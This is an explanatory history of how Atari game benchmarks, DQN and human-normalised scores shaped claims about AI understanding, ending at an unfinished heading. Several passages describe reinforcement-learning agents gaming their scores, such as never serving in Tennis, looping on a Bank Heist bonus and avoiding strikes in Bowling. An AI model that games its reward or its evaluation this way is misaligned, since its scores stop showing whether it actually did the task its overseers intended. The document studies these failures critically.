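# How video game benchmarks shaped what AI researchers counted as understanding a task

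## What a game benchmark is and why AI research wanted one

A game benchmark is a video game or board game that researchers use as a shared test for artificial intelligence (AI) programs. Every program plays the same game under the same scoring rule, so researchers can compare methods by their scores. From 2012 on, researchers relied largely on game benchmarks to judge programs that learn to act. They began with games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, and went on to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player commands an army and sees only part of the map; Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five; and Minecraft, an open world of blocks with no fixed way to win. Each game made it easy to measure one sense in which a program can do a task. Whether a program that scores well also understands the task depends on what counts as understanding.

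### How a program learns a game

Most of the programs in this history learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at collecting as much reward as possible. A very small game illustrates this. The screen is a grid five squares wide and ten tall. A piece of fruit appears in a random column of the top row and falls one row per tick. The player has a basket, one square wide, on the bottom row, and can move it one square left or right or leave it in place at each tick. The game ends after twenty pieces of fruit.

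The program that plays the game is the agent. At each step it receives an observation (here the fifty squares and their contents) and picks an action (here one of the three moves). The game then moves to its next position and gives the training process a number, the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 when fruit lands in the basket and 0 at every other step. One complete game, from the first fruit to the last, is an episode. The rule that leads from observation to action is the agent's policy. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to make actions that tended to lead to reward more likely.

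The trouble is that reward often comes late. A move to the left while the fruit is still near the top earns nothing at the time, though without it the catch may be impossible. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a catch rewarded on the ninth step from now adds 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, to the present return. A basket that moves at random will catch about four pieces of fruit in twenty, while a policy that always moves towards the fruit's column catches all twenty.

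Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describes the agent's goal as, roughly, getting as much reward as it can over the long run. This rests on the reward hypothesis, the strong assumption that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. "Goal" is therefore a technical term, and an agent can have a goal in this sense whether or not anything inside its network represents fruit, baskets or catching. The designers choose the reward, and they may reward something slightly different from the task they intended.

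### Shared tasks and a single number

A game becomes a benchmark when researchers agree to compare methods on it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which researchers have adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric reduces performance to one number. In a game benchmark, the game replaces the dataset, and the number is usually the score or the share of matches won.

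Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, traced how AI research came to work this way. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives. They also used 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 to estimate how often researchers published on five kinds of method. By their account, until the mid-1980s the US defence research agency DARPA gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions. The groups could not agree on what a good theory of intelligence would look like, and they supported their claims with demonstrations on toy problems. A history of the period that Koch and Peterson quote describes the agency's managers judging progress partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

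In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech, and whichever program got the most words right on new recordings would win its team the grant. The first contest, in 1987, set a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model won narrowly, and the following year, with five more teams competing, it won easily. Counting correct words was a crude measure that ignored meaning and gave every word equal weight. Still, within two years the contests settled a dispute that researchers had failed to settle by argument. Other branches of AI adopted the method, and a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publishing at the main machine learning conferences.

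Koch and Peterson think this reduced the variety of methods in the field. Reviewers had once also considered how well a method's results could be explained or how little data it needed, but now accuracy came first. After a neural network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, the number of publications on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) rose sharply, while the number on rival methods stayed flat. They call the result a "monoculture". The publication counts establish the narrowing, at least up to 2018, but can't by themselves show that benchmarks caused it. Koch and Peterson also give much of the credit to fast graphics chips, huge datasets and the money of large technology firms. Their main cases are speech and images rather than games, but the incentive carries over easily enough, and Raji and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has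 its own long-standing culture of benchmarking, on Atari, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Go.

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, tell a longer story through three cases. In the early 1960s, Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs shared a set of 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored 19.6% on these characters. Nobody could have seen this gap while each laboratory tested on its own data. The second case is the DARPA contests, though Orr and Kang date them from 1986 and credit a different manager, Charles Wayne. In Koch and Peterson's version, Wayne ran the first contest on Sears's plan. The third case is the Netflix Prize of 2006, which offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in predicting how customers would rate films. A team reached the target in 2009. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, and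 by then the company was moving to streaming, where ratings mattered less than what people watched.

Orr and Kang picked these episodes because they are striking, and they do not offer them as a full history. Still, the first and last are useful to compare. Highleyman's characters showed that a claim was too good to be true. The Netflix leaderboard measured real progress, but at something that had stopped mattering. This is called a failure of construct validity, which means the test no longer measured what it was supposed to represent.

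### The precedent of chess

AI researchers used chess as a benchmark before they used video games. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time for chess by calling the game the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used in much of their work. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, asks why chess won this role over other games with clear rules, such as checkers or Go, and attributes much of its success to the culture around the game. Chess had a written notation, a large stock of recorded games, tournaments, and numerical ratings that let anyone track a program's improvement from year to year. It also had prestige, since people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

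Minimax came to dominate computer chess. The program lists its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on until the tree of possibilities grows too large. A formula scores the positions at the ends of the branches, for instance by counting 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the highest score available and its opponent the lowest. Only the scoring formula requires much knowledge of chess, and the program plays better on a faster computer without any new ideas. Methods closer to human play, which examine a few promising lines of play, had nearly vanished from competition by the mid-1970s. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

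John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, thought the field had learned rather little from computer chess. He compared it to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he said, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that one could "bypass deep thinking in playing chess". Two AI pioneers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had insisted in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, but a program's reasons didn't count in tournaments. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the preoccupation with games and wanted machines that dealt with the physical world. Similarly, the Computer History Museum notes that a view of intelligence built on logic and problem-solving neglects its bodily, emotional, social and cultural forms.

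Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, give the standard reply that as soon as a machine solves a problem, people decide the problem never needed intelligence. The reply has some force, but it does not justify treating chess as a model problem for AI research. Researchers had promised that progress on chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, and Schaul and colleagues' verdict on that promise is "well, no". Attention shifted to Go, where minimax worked badly. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recounts how DeepMind combined neural networks with a different kind of search in AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

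### The case for video games

Despite the experience with chess, researchers turned to more games, partly for practical reasons. Togelius (2016) recounts in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* that he began his doctorate intending to work with robots that would learn from their mistakes. He found that a robot needed thousands of attempts at each task, at a few minutes an attempt, and usually broke down or changed its behaviour as the batteries ran low. Many video games can run far faster than real time. Schaul and colleagues mention a version of *Super Mario Bros.* that runs a couple of hundred games a second.

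Their other arguments are better. A game's score is a ready-made reward, often fine-grained enough that a weak agent can earn something and a strong agent much more. Designers shape games so that people can learn them gradually, which also suits learning programs. Commercial studios supply a wide variety of games at their own expense, and they don't design them to favor any researcher's algorithm. Video games also require more of a player than board games do. Togelius points out that a player of *Super Mario Bros.* has to react quickly, plan a route, predict where enemies will be and trade risk against reward, all at once. Schaul and colleagues add that games are fun, familiar to the public and easier to get funded.

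Behind the practical case stood a theoretical one. The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and written it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

V_μ(π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes μ, so simple environments count more. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate it, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Schaul and colleagues proposed a workable substitute that limits the environments to games, samples from them, and caps computing time. On this view, researchers can learn a good deal about an agent from a large, varied collection of games but little from a single game.

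The weakness of a game benchmark is its sample of games, because researchers can tune their programs to it. Togelius describes a car-racing contest in which the early winners used neural networks that learned to steer. Later winners mostly kept the car on the track with hand-written rules and used learning only to memorise the track's shape. The entries got better every year, but the improvement was little evidence of greater intelligence. A fixed collection of well-known games, such as the Arcade Learning Environment for Atari, encourages the same kind of tuning, so Togelius and his colleagues set up a competition on ten games that entrants had never seen. The speech contests of the 1980s had similarly tested systems on new recordings, a check that is missing when an agent is trained and tested on the same game.

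### What would count as understanding

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which assumed what they had to prove. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his advice that a researcher should call the main loop "G0034" and then see whether he can convince anyone that it "implements some part of understanding". Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks named after the skill researchers hope to test, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and to the way DeepMind's staff spoke of AlphaGo's goal and of what it thought during a match. Mitchell argues that such shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems.

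Suppose, then, that the policy in the fruit game is simply G0034. What would justify saying that it understands the task? Experiments with games have applied five tests:

- A high score. G0034 catches nineteen pieces of fruit out of twenty.
- Beating people. A practised human player catches seventeen. (Whether such a comparison is fair depends on how fast each side can move and what each can see.)
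- Holding up when the game is changed. The experimenter turns the fruit blue or makes it fall faster, and G0034 still catches it with no further training, which makes this a zero-shot test.
- Taking on a new goal. Told to dodge the fruit, G0034 dodges it.
- Working out the goal unaided. With no score and no instructions, G0034 discovers from playing that the basket is for catching.

A player's score doesn't always reflect how well it understands the task. Suppose the programmer forgot to randomise the columns, so the fruit falls in the same places in every episode. A fixed list of moves that ignores the screen, which researchers call an open-loop policy, will then catch all twenty pieces and beat the human player. Once the columns vary again, it does no better than a basket moving at random. An agent that follows the fruit will survive that change, but it may be useless when instructed to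 dodge, because training rewarded only catching and gave it no way to take an instruction. People often understand the task before they can do it well. A newcomer can see within seconds what the basket is for and still miss fruit for the rest of the afternoon.

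## 2012 to 2015: Atari scores as a measure of general competence

A library of Atari 2600 games was the first video game benchmark to become a standard for learning agents. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted to measure general competency, the ability to do well at many kinds of task without experts adapting the program to each one. They argued that a few test problems designed by the researchers themselves could not measure this ability. The Atari had more than 500 games by outside designers, including shooters, sports games and puzzles.

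### General competency as a procedure

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a learning program play Atari games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step, the agent receives the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours and chooses one of the 18 actions the controller allows. These are the nine joystick positions, each with the button pressed or not. The reward is the change in the game's score. An episode ends when the game ends or, in the experiments of 2012, after five minutes. The agent is not given the rules or a list of the objects on the screen. At full speed, the emulator runs about a hundred times faster than the console did, so an experiment can include thousands of games.

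Machine learning researchers normally develop a method on one set of data and test it on another, and Bellemare and colleagues applied this rule to whole games. They tuned settings such as the learning rate on five games: *Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. For the test, they started from Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari games, kept the 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode, and drew 50 at random. Ideally, a team would run its method on those 50 only once and change nothing afterwards. One of their five methods tried to pick out objects on the screen and sort them into classes. It did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the others, a weakness that results from the tuning games alone would not have shown.

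"Unseen" had a narrow meaning here, though. The learning algorithm and its settings carried over from the five games to the fifty, but the agent learned a separate policy for each game from scratch. It trained on that game for 5,000 episodes, and its score was the average over 500 more episodes in which it no longer learned. The evaluation therefore did not test whether an agent trained on *Asterix* could play *Zaxxon*.

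*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a learning algorithm that can play the console's whole range of games as one that "can be considered to be generally competent". That description is defensible for the algorithm but would be false of any policy it produces. The distinction is easy to miss because people watching a video of an agent playing are seeing a policy.

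### A finite version of universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) provided a theoretical model for scoring an agent across many environments. It defines intelligence as Υ, a weighted sum of V, the total reward an agent can expect in each environment. Each environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so every extra bit halves the weight. The definition includes only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1.

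Legg and Hutter apply their formula to the chess computer Deep Blue, which scores very high in one fairly complex environment and low in all others. Its universal intelligence is therefore very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would rank higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

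They also expected that any practical test would have to make do with a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build such a test from the formula itself. Joel Veness was also one of the four authors of the ALE paper, which took the more practical view that formal measures could not yet rival a large set of games designed for people. With n games, and z_g standing for an agent's score on game g after rescaling to a common range, the Atari counterpart of the sum is simply an average:

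(1/n) · Σ_g z_g

Legg and Hutter's formula and the average Atari score both add up performance over environments, but they weight the environments differently. The average counts every game equally, while Legg and Hutter's sum would give Atari games almost no weight. An Atari cartridge holds 2 to 4 kilobytes, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000 bits. Even if the shortest description of a game were only a tenth as long as the smaller cartridge, the game's weight in the sum would be below 2^(−1,600), and the entire Atari library would add almost nothing. Dropping Legg and Hutter's weights may be no great loss, since the case for them rests on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but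 rejects that appeal to Occam's razor.

The second difference is more serious. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent includes its own learning process and V counts reward from the first step, so slow learning lowers the agent's score. An Atari score measures only how well the agent plays after training, so an agent that needed 5,000 games to reach a given level gets the same score as one that needed five.

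Legg and Hutter also noted a problem that applies to both measures. A tester cannot explain a goal to a rat or a simple program, and has to convey it through rewards. This makes it hard to separate learning what the task is from solving it. An agent may get a low Atari score because it never discovered what earns points, or because it did but lacked the skill to earn them.

### The deep Q-network

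The learning methods of 2012 relied on hand-designed descriptions of the screen, such as a list of which colours appear in which region. They beat trivial strategies, like pressing random buttons or holding one button down, in 40 of 55 games, but mostly played badly. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, then a small London company, replaced these descriptions with a neural network that learned from the pixels. They called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN.

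Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew Q exactly could play perfectly by always picking the action with the highest value. DQN learns an estimate of Q by repeating the following steps millions of times.

1. The program converts the last four frames it has processed to grey and shrinks each to 84 by 84 pixels. It needs several frames because a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
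2. The network turns these pixels into one number for each available action, its estimate of Q. Its first layers are convolutional, which means that they look for the same small patterns everywhere on the screen.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number. With a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1 early in training, it takes a random action instead, so that it keeps trying new things. In most games it repeats the chosen action for four frames, which makes about fifteen decisions a second.
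4. The program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory that holds the latest million such records.
5. It draws 32 records at random from the memory and adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))², where the target y is

y = r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor (0.99 in the later version), s′ is the next situation and a′ ranges over the actions available there. Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. The agent moves left and earns nothing, and the network's highest estimate for any action in the next situation is 2.5. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 2.475, so training raises the original estimate slightly. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from a reward to the moves that made it possible.

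Two parts of this procedure are meant to keep training stable, since earlier attempts to combine neural networks with this kind of learning had often failed. The random draws from memory, known as experience replay, break up long runs of nearly identical screens. Without them, an agent that favours moving left would soon train on little except the left side of the screen. The other part is θ⁻, an older copy of the network's parameters. In the 2015 version, the program refreshes this copy only every 10,000 steps, so the training target doesn't change with every adjustment to the network.

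Because point scales vary widely between games, Mnih and colleagues also changed the reward during training, counting every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This clipping let them use the same learning rate for all games but, as they acknowledged, it also meant that the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. Researchers still evaluated agents on the real game score, so from the start they judged agents on a different quantity from the one used in training.

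The first version of DQN played seven Atari games. It beat an expert human player at *Breakout* (168 points to 31), *Enduro* and *Pong*. At *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to rescue divers and surface before its air runs out, it scored 1,705 against the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed such failures to the need for a strategy over long stretches of time.

### Forty-nine games and one tester

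Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and in February 2015 *Nature* published a larger study with "human-level control" in its title. Shane Legg and Joel Veness were among its authors. The network had grown to about 1.5 million parameters, and DQN now trained on 49 games for 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of continuous play per game. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) puts the total at 9.8 billion frames, or about 5.2 years of play. The DeepMind team chose the settings through an informal search on five games, including *Breakout*, and also counted those five in the results.

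For comparison, a professional games tester played each game on the same emulator with the sound off. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around twenty episodes of at most five minutes each. The study counted an agent's performance as human-level if its margin over random play was at least 75% of the tester's, and DQN reached that level on 29 of the 49 games.

Google Research, in its announcement *From Pixels to Actions*, called the DQN work "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" and imagined users asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Games researchers were also impressed. Plaat recalls the 2013 result as a "new shock" to a field that had thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, refer to the "much publicized"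 DQN.

Some of this enthusiasm was well founded, because one algorithm with one set of settings had learned dozens of very different games from pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) argues that the games vary too much for tuning alone to produce such results. But the announcement described an "agent" as general when it was the training procedure that was general. The trip through Europe is also a poor comparison, because it has no running score and nobody can attempt it thousands of times to see what works.

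### The human-normalised score

A point in *Breakout* is worth far more than a point in *Video Pinball*, so the 2015 study rescaled each score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The scale sets random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN scored 401.2, random play 1.7 and the tester 31.8, which puts DQN at 1,327%. In *Frostbite*, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, DQN scored 328.3, random play 65.2 and the tester 4,334.7, which puts DQN at 6.2%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores underground rooms and collects keys, DQN scored no points.

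| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Video Pinball* | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| *Boxing* | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| *Frostbite* | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 328.3 | 6.2% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0% |

The very high percentages result in large part from a small denominator, which is the tester's margin over random play. In *Video Pinball* the tester scored only 6% more than random play, and in *Boxing* only 4.2 points more. The percentages also depend heavily on who the human is. At *Seaquest*, the beginner in the 2012 experiments averaged 156 points, while the 2015 tester scored 20,182.

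Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN's mean human-normalized score over all 49 games was 241.1% and its median was 93.5%. Judged by the mean, DQN was more than twice as good as a person, but judged by the median, it was slightly worse. The top three games account for almost half of the total used to calculate the mean, which falls to about 136% without them. The mean also weights progress oddly. Scoring a tenth more in *Breakout* would have raised it by 2.7 percentage points, while going from zero to the human tester's level in *Montezuma's Revenge* would have added only 2.0.

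The median avoids this distortion but hides failures. It is the score of the middle game, which for DQN was *Fishing Derby*, and it would have been the same if the agent had scored 0% on all 24 games below that one. Bellemare and colleagues had noticed these problems in 2012. In their results, one method looked far better on average than the rest entirely because of *Zaxxon*. They recommended also plotting the share of games on which a method reaches each score level, though a single percentage was much easier to quote. They also had doubts about human scores, because people often play without trying to maximise points, and they bring knowledge that a program lacks.

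The individual figures are also less reliable than they look, because each came from one training run. When Daley and Amato retrained DQN with the same computations rearranged to run faster, its score on *Frostbite* rose from 6.2% to 59.5% and its score on *Star Gunner* fell from 598% to 126%. They attribute part of their overall improvement to running several copies of a game at once, but they also expect chance alone to produce large differences. DQN's critics later often used *Frostbite* as an example.

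### The tunnel in *Breakout*

The best-known behaviour from the 2015 study is DQN's tunnelling. After enough training, DQN knocks out the bricks at one side of the wall until a gap opens, then sends the ball through it. The ball bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks while the paddle is hardly needed. The researchers presented this as the discovery of the best strategy for the game and as evidence that DQN could learn fairly long-term plans. In a human player, tunnelling would be such a plan, because a person knows what the tunnel is for and would probably dig on the other side if the first were blocked.

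The update rule can explain this behavior more simply. At some point in training, the ball slips behind the wall by luck and a burst of rewards follows. Training raises the values of the situations just before the burst, then of those before them, until moves that widen a gap at the edge are valued slightly above other moves. The network doesn't need to represent a tunnel or a wall, or plan far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 and fifteen decisions a second, a reward a little under seven seconds away counts for 0.37 of its value, and a reward a minute away for about 0.0001. In the real game, the upper rows of bricks are worth more points, which gives a human a good reason to get behind the wall, but this can't explain the network's behavior because clipping made every brick worth 1 during training.

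DQN may or may not have had some notion of a tunnel. Either way, it would behave the same in the unaltered version of Breakout and get the same score. An experimenter could test for the difference by changing the wall or the paddle and checking whether the digging still made sense, but the 2015 study did not do that. The console is also deterministic, so even a memorised sequence of moves can look purposeful.

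Evidence from the network's value estimates was mixed. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues plotted the estimate during a few moments of *Seaquest*. It jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and dropped back once the enemy was gone, so the network was evidently tracking events that mattered for the score. But van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates with the returns its policies earned and found that the estimates were too high in all 49 games, sometimes by a huge margin. The cause is the "max" in the update rule. If several actions are equally good and each estimate contains some random error, the highest estimate will usually be too high, and the program then bases further estimates on it. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, scores fell as the overestimates grew. When van Hasselt and colleagues changed the rule to use one set of parameters to choose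 the action and another to estimate its value, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Liang, Machado and colleagues tested how much of DQN's success depended on what its network had learned about each game. They used fixed descriptions of the screen and added facts about relative position, such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel". With only this addition, their agent won at *Pong* by an average of 20 to 15, while earlier agents of this type had rarely scored more than a few points. After they added information about movement and improved object detection, the agent became competitive with DQN across the benchmark. They concluded that the general form of DQN's representations may often matter more than the specific features it learns. *Breakout* fits this conclusion less well,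 since their first version scored only 13.5, compared with DQN's 401.

### Winning by refusing to play

One result in the 2012 paper casts doubt on high scores of any kind. One of the baseline agents held the joystick in one position for the whole episode. It did better than every learning method in *Tennis*, *Double Dunk* (a basketball game) and *Journey Escape*, because an agent that never really starts playing never loses a point. In *Journey Escape* it scored 0, while the best learner scored −8,441. Bellemare and colleagues explain that winning a point in *Tennis* takes fairly elaborate behaviour, whereas it is simple to avoid losing one. An agent could refuse to serve indefinitely, which is partly why ALE has an option to end an episode after a fixed number of frames.

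Human normalisation can make an agent that avoids playing look skilled. In the 2015 figures for *Tennis*, random play scores −23.8 and the human tester −8.9, so an agent that never serves, and therefore finishes on 0, would get 23.8 / 14.9, or 160% of human performance. DQN scored −2.5, or 143%, but readers can't tell from that score whether it had learned to return the ball or to put off serving. In *Double Dunk*, the tester lost by 15.5 points and random play by 18.6, so an agent that did nothing and finished on 0 would get 600%, while DQN, which did play, got 17%.

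## 2015 to 2020: what an Atari score did and did not show

The Atari 2600 could not generate random numbers. On the emulator, a game always starts from the same position, and the same joystick movements lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore win with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of moves that ignores what is on the screen, as in the fruit game with fixed columns. The designers of the Arcade Learning Environment knew this, and in 2015 they introduced a program that played this way.

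### The Brute and sticky actions

Machado and colleagues, three of whom had helped design the benchmark, explain how the program, called the Brute, works. It treats each distinct history of actions and screens in an episode as a separate position and stores these positions in a tree. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once from a given position shows exactly where it leads. The program then works backwards from the ends of the branches, giving each action the value of the best result found after it. It follows the best path found so far but occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. Nothing it learns in one position carries over to another, even if the two look similar. Even so, in the 2015 trial the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

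Machado and colleagues proposed a small change to the emulator, which they called sticky actions. At each frame, the emulator carries out the agent's new action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about a 180th of a second, which a human player would not notice. But a memorised list of actions no longer works, because the chance that ten changes of action in a row all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and after one late move the rest of the list no longer fits the game.

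To test the idea, they ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on each of the five tuning games from 2012 and averaged the scores from the last 100 episodes. The table's last column gives random-play scores reported in *Agent57* (2020), by Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 210 |
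| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 364 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 68 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 148 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With them, it did little better than random play on any of the five games, while DQN's scores hardly changed. DQN was evidently not replaying a fixed list of moves, but the test was mild. The agents had also trained with sticky actions, so it was not a zero-shot test, and sticky actions affected only the timing of moves, not the screens or the rules.

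Researchers had already tried other ways of adding randomness. The 2015 DQN study made the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start of each evaluation game. The game is still deterministic after the wait, so programs like the Brute still do well, and in *Freeway* the wait has no effect at all. Researchers can also replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but this penalises even agents that don't rely on memorised moves. In *Q\*bert*, for example, one wrong hop takes the player off the edge of a pyramid and costs a life. In 2015 experiments that Machado and colleagues reproduce, Hausknecht and Stone compared these options on an agent that memorised and another that had trained with some randomness. Repeating the last action hurt the memorising agent more than any other option did, and hurt the other agent the least.

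### How the rules drifted

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the benchmark, and Machado and colleagues found that many compared scores from effectively different tests.

The most serious change was that later teams often ignored the 2012 split between tuning games and test games and tuned on the entire collection. Some chose separate settings for each game. A high average obtained this way is much weaker evidence of how a method would do on an unseen game.

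Teams also changed which policy they scored. Following the DQN study, many evaluated the network at intervals during training and reported the best version. Scores vary by luck from one evaluation to the next, so the highest of many is biased upwards. Reporting only the best version also hides cases where an agent learns to play well and then gets worse. In *Centipede*, the agent with fixed screen descriptions that had rivalled DQN reached a high score early in training and then lost the ability. DQN had a much lower best score but kept more of what it had learned. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes instead.

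Many Atari games give the player several lives, and the DQN team ended each training episode when the agent lost one. Because no reward could follow a lost life, this gave the agent a signal that dying is bad, which the score alone did not provide. Other researchers ended episodes only when the game was over, but papers still compared the two kinds of result.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) pointed out that scores also depend on the time limit. Some papers stopped games after five minutes and others after thirty. A good agent never dies in *Atlantis*, so its score there is about six times as high with the longer limit. They thought one published *Atlantis* score, 2,311,815, was almost certainly impossible to reach within the thirty minutes allowed. They also found that the emulator subtracts a million points when the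 score in *Asterix* reaches a million, so an agent that played almost perfectly could have a lower reported score than a weaker one.

A score may reward the wrong thing even if everyone measures it the same way. Machado and colleagues remark that in some games an agent can maximise its score by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. They kept the score as their measure because everyone else used it. Toromanoff and colleagues later saw agents fall into such loops. In *Bank Heist*, a bonus reappeared whenever their agent changed level, and the agent kept collecting it until time ran out. The agent had found this easy source of points early and never left it, even though the loop did not produce a good score.

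In *Bowling*, the agent learned to avoid strikes because of the reward used for training. Every increase in score counted as 1, so knocking pins down a few at a time gave more reward than a strike. The policy was a sensible response to that reward, but it would have been a misleading sign of what the agent understood about bowling.

### Superhuman compared with whom

Toromanoff and colleagues found world records for 58 games and compared them with the usual human baseline, the games tester's scores. On the human-normalised scale, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%.

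This made published results look much weaker. Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% on the old scale, which sounds like twice human ability. With the records set at 100%, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. Rainbow-IQN, a stronger agent that Toromanoff and colleagues built, beat the record in four of 58 games, even with no time limit. In most of the others, it scored less than a tenth of the way from random play to the record.

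On the same scale, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under the rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended. The whole advance from DQN to Rainbow was about 1.8 points under matching rules, so the drift in protocol mattered nearly as much as six improvements to the algorithm. The estimate is rough, because Toromanoff and colleagues used their own version of Rainbow and trained it only once on most games.

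World records are a harsh standard. A record is one person's best game, often several hours long, while an agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. In games that a good player can continue indefinitely, the record also measures stamina. But "superhuman" had come to mean "better than a tester with two hours' practice", which few readers would have guessed. The human score also differed between papers. In *Seaquest*, it was 20,182 in the 2015 DQN study and 42,055 in the figures that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used five years later.

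### *Montezuma's Revenge* and Go-Explore

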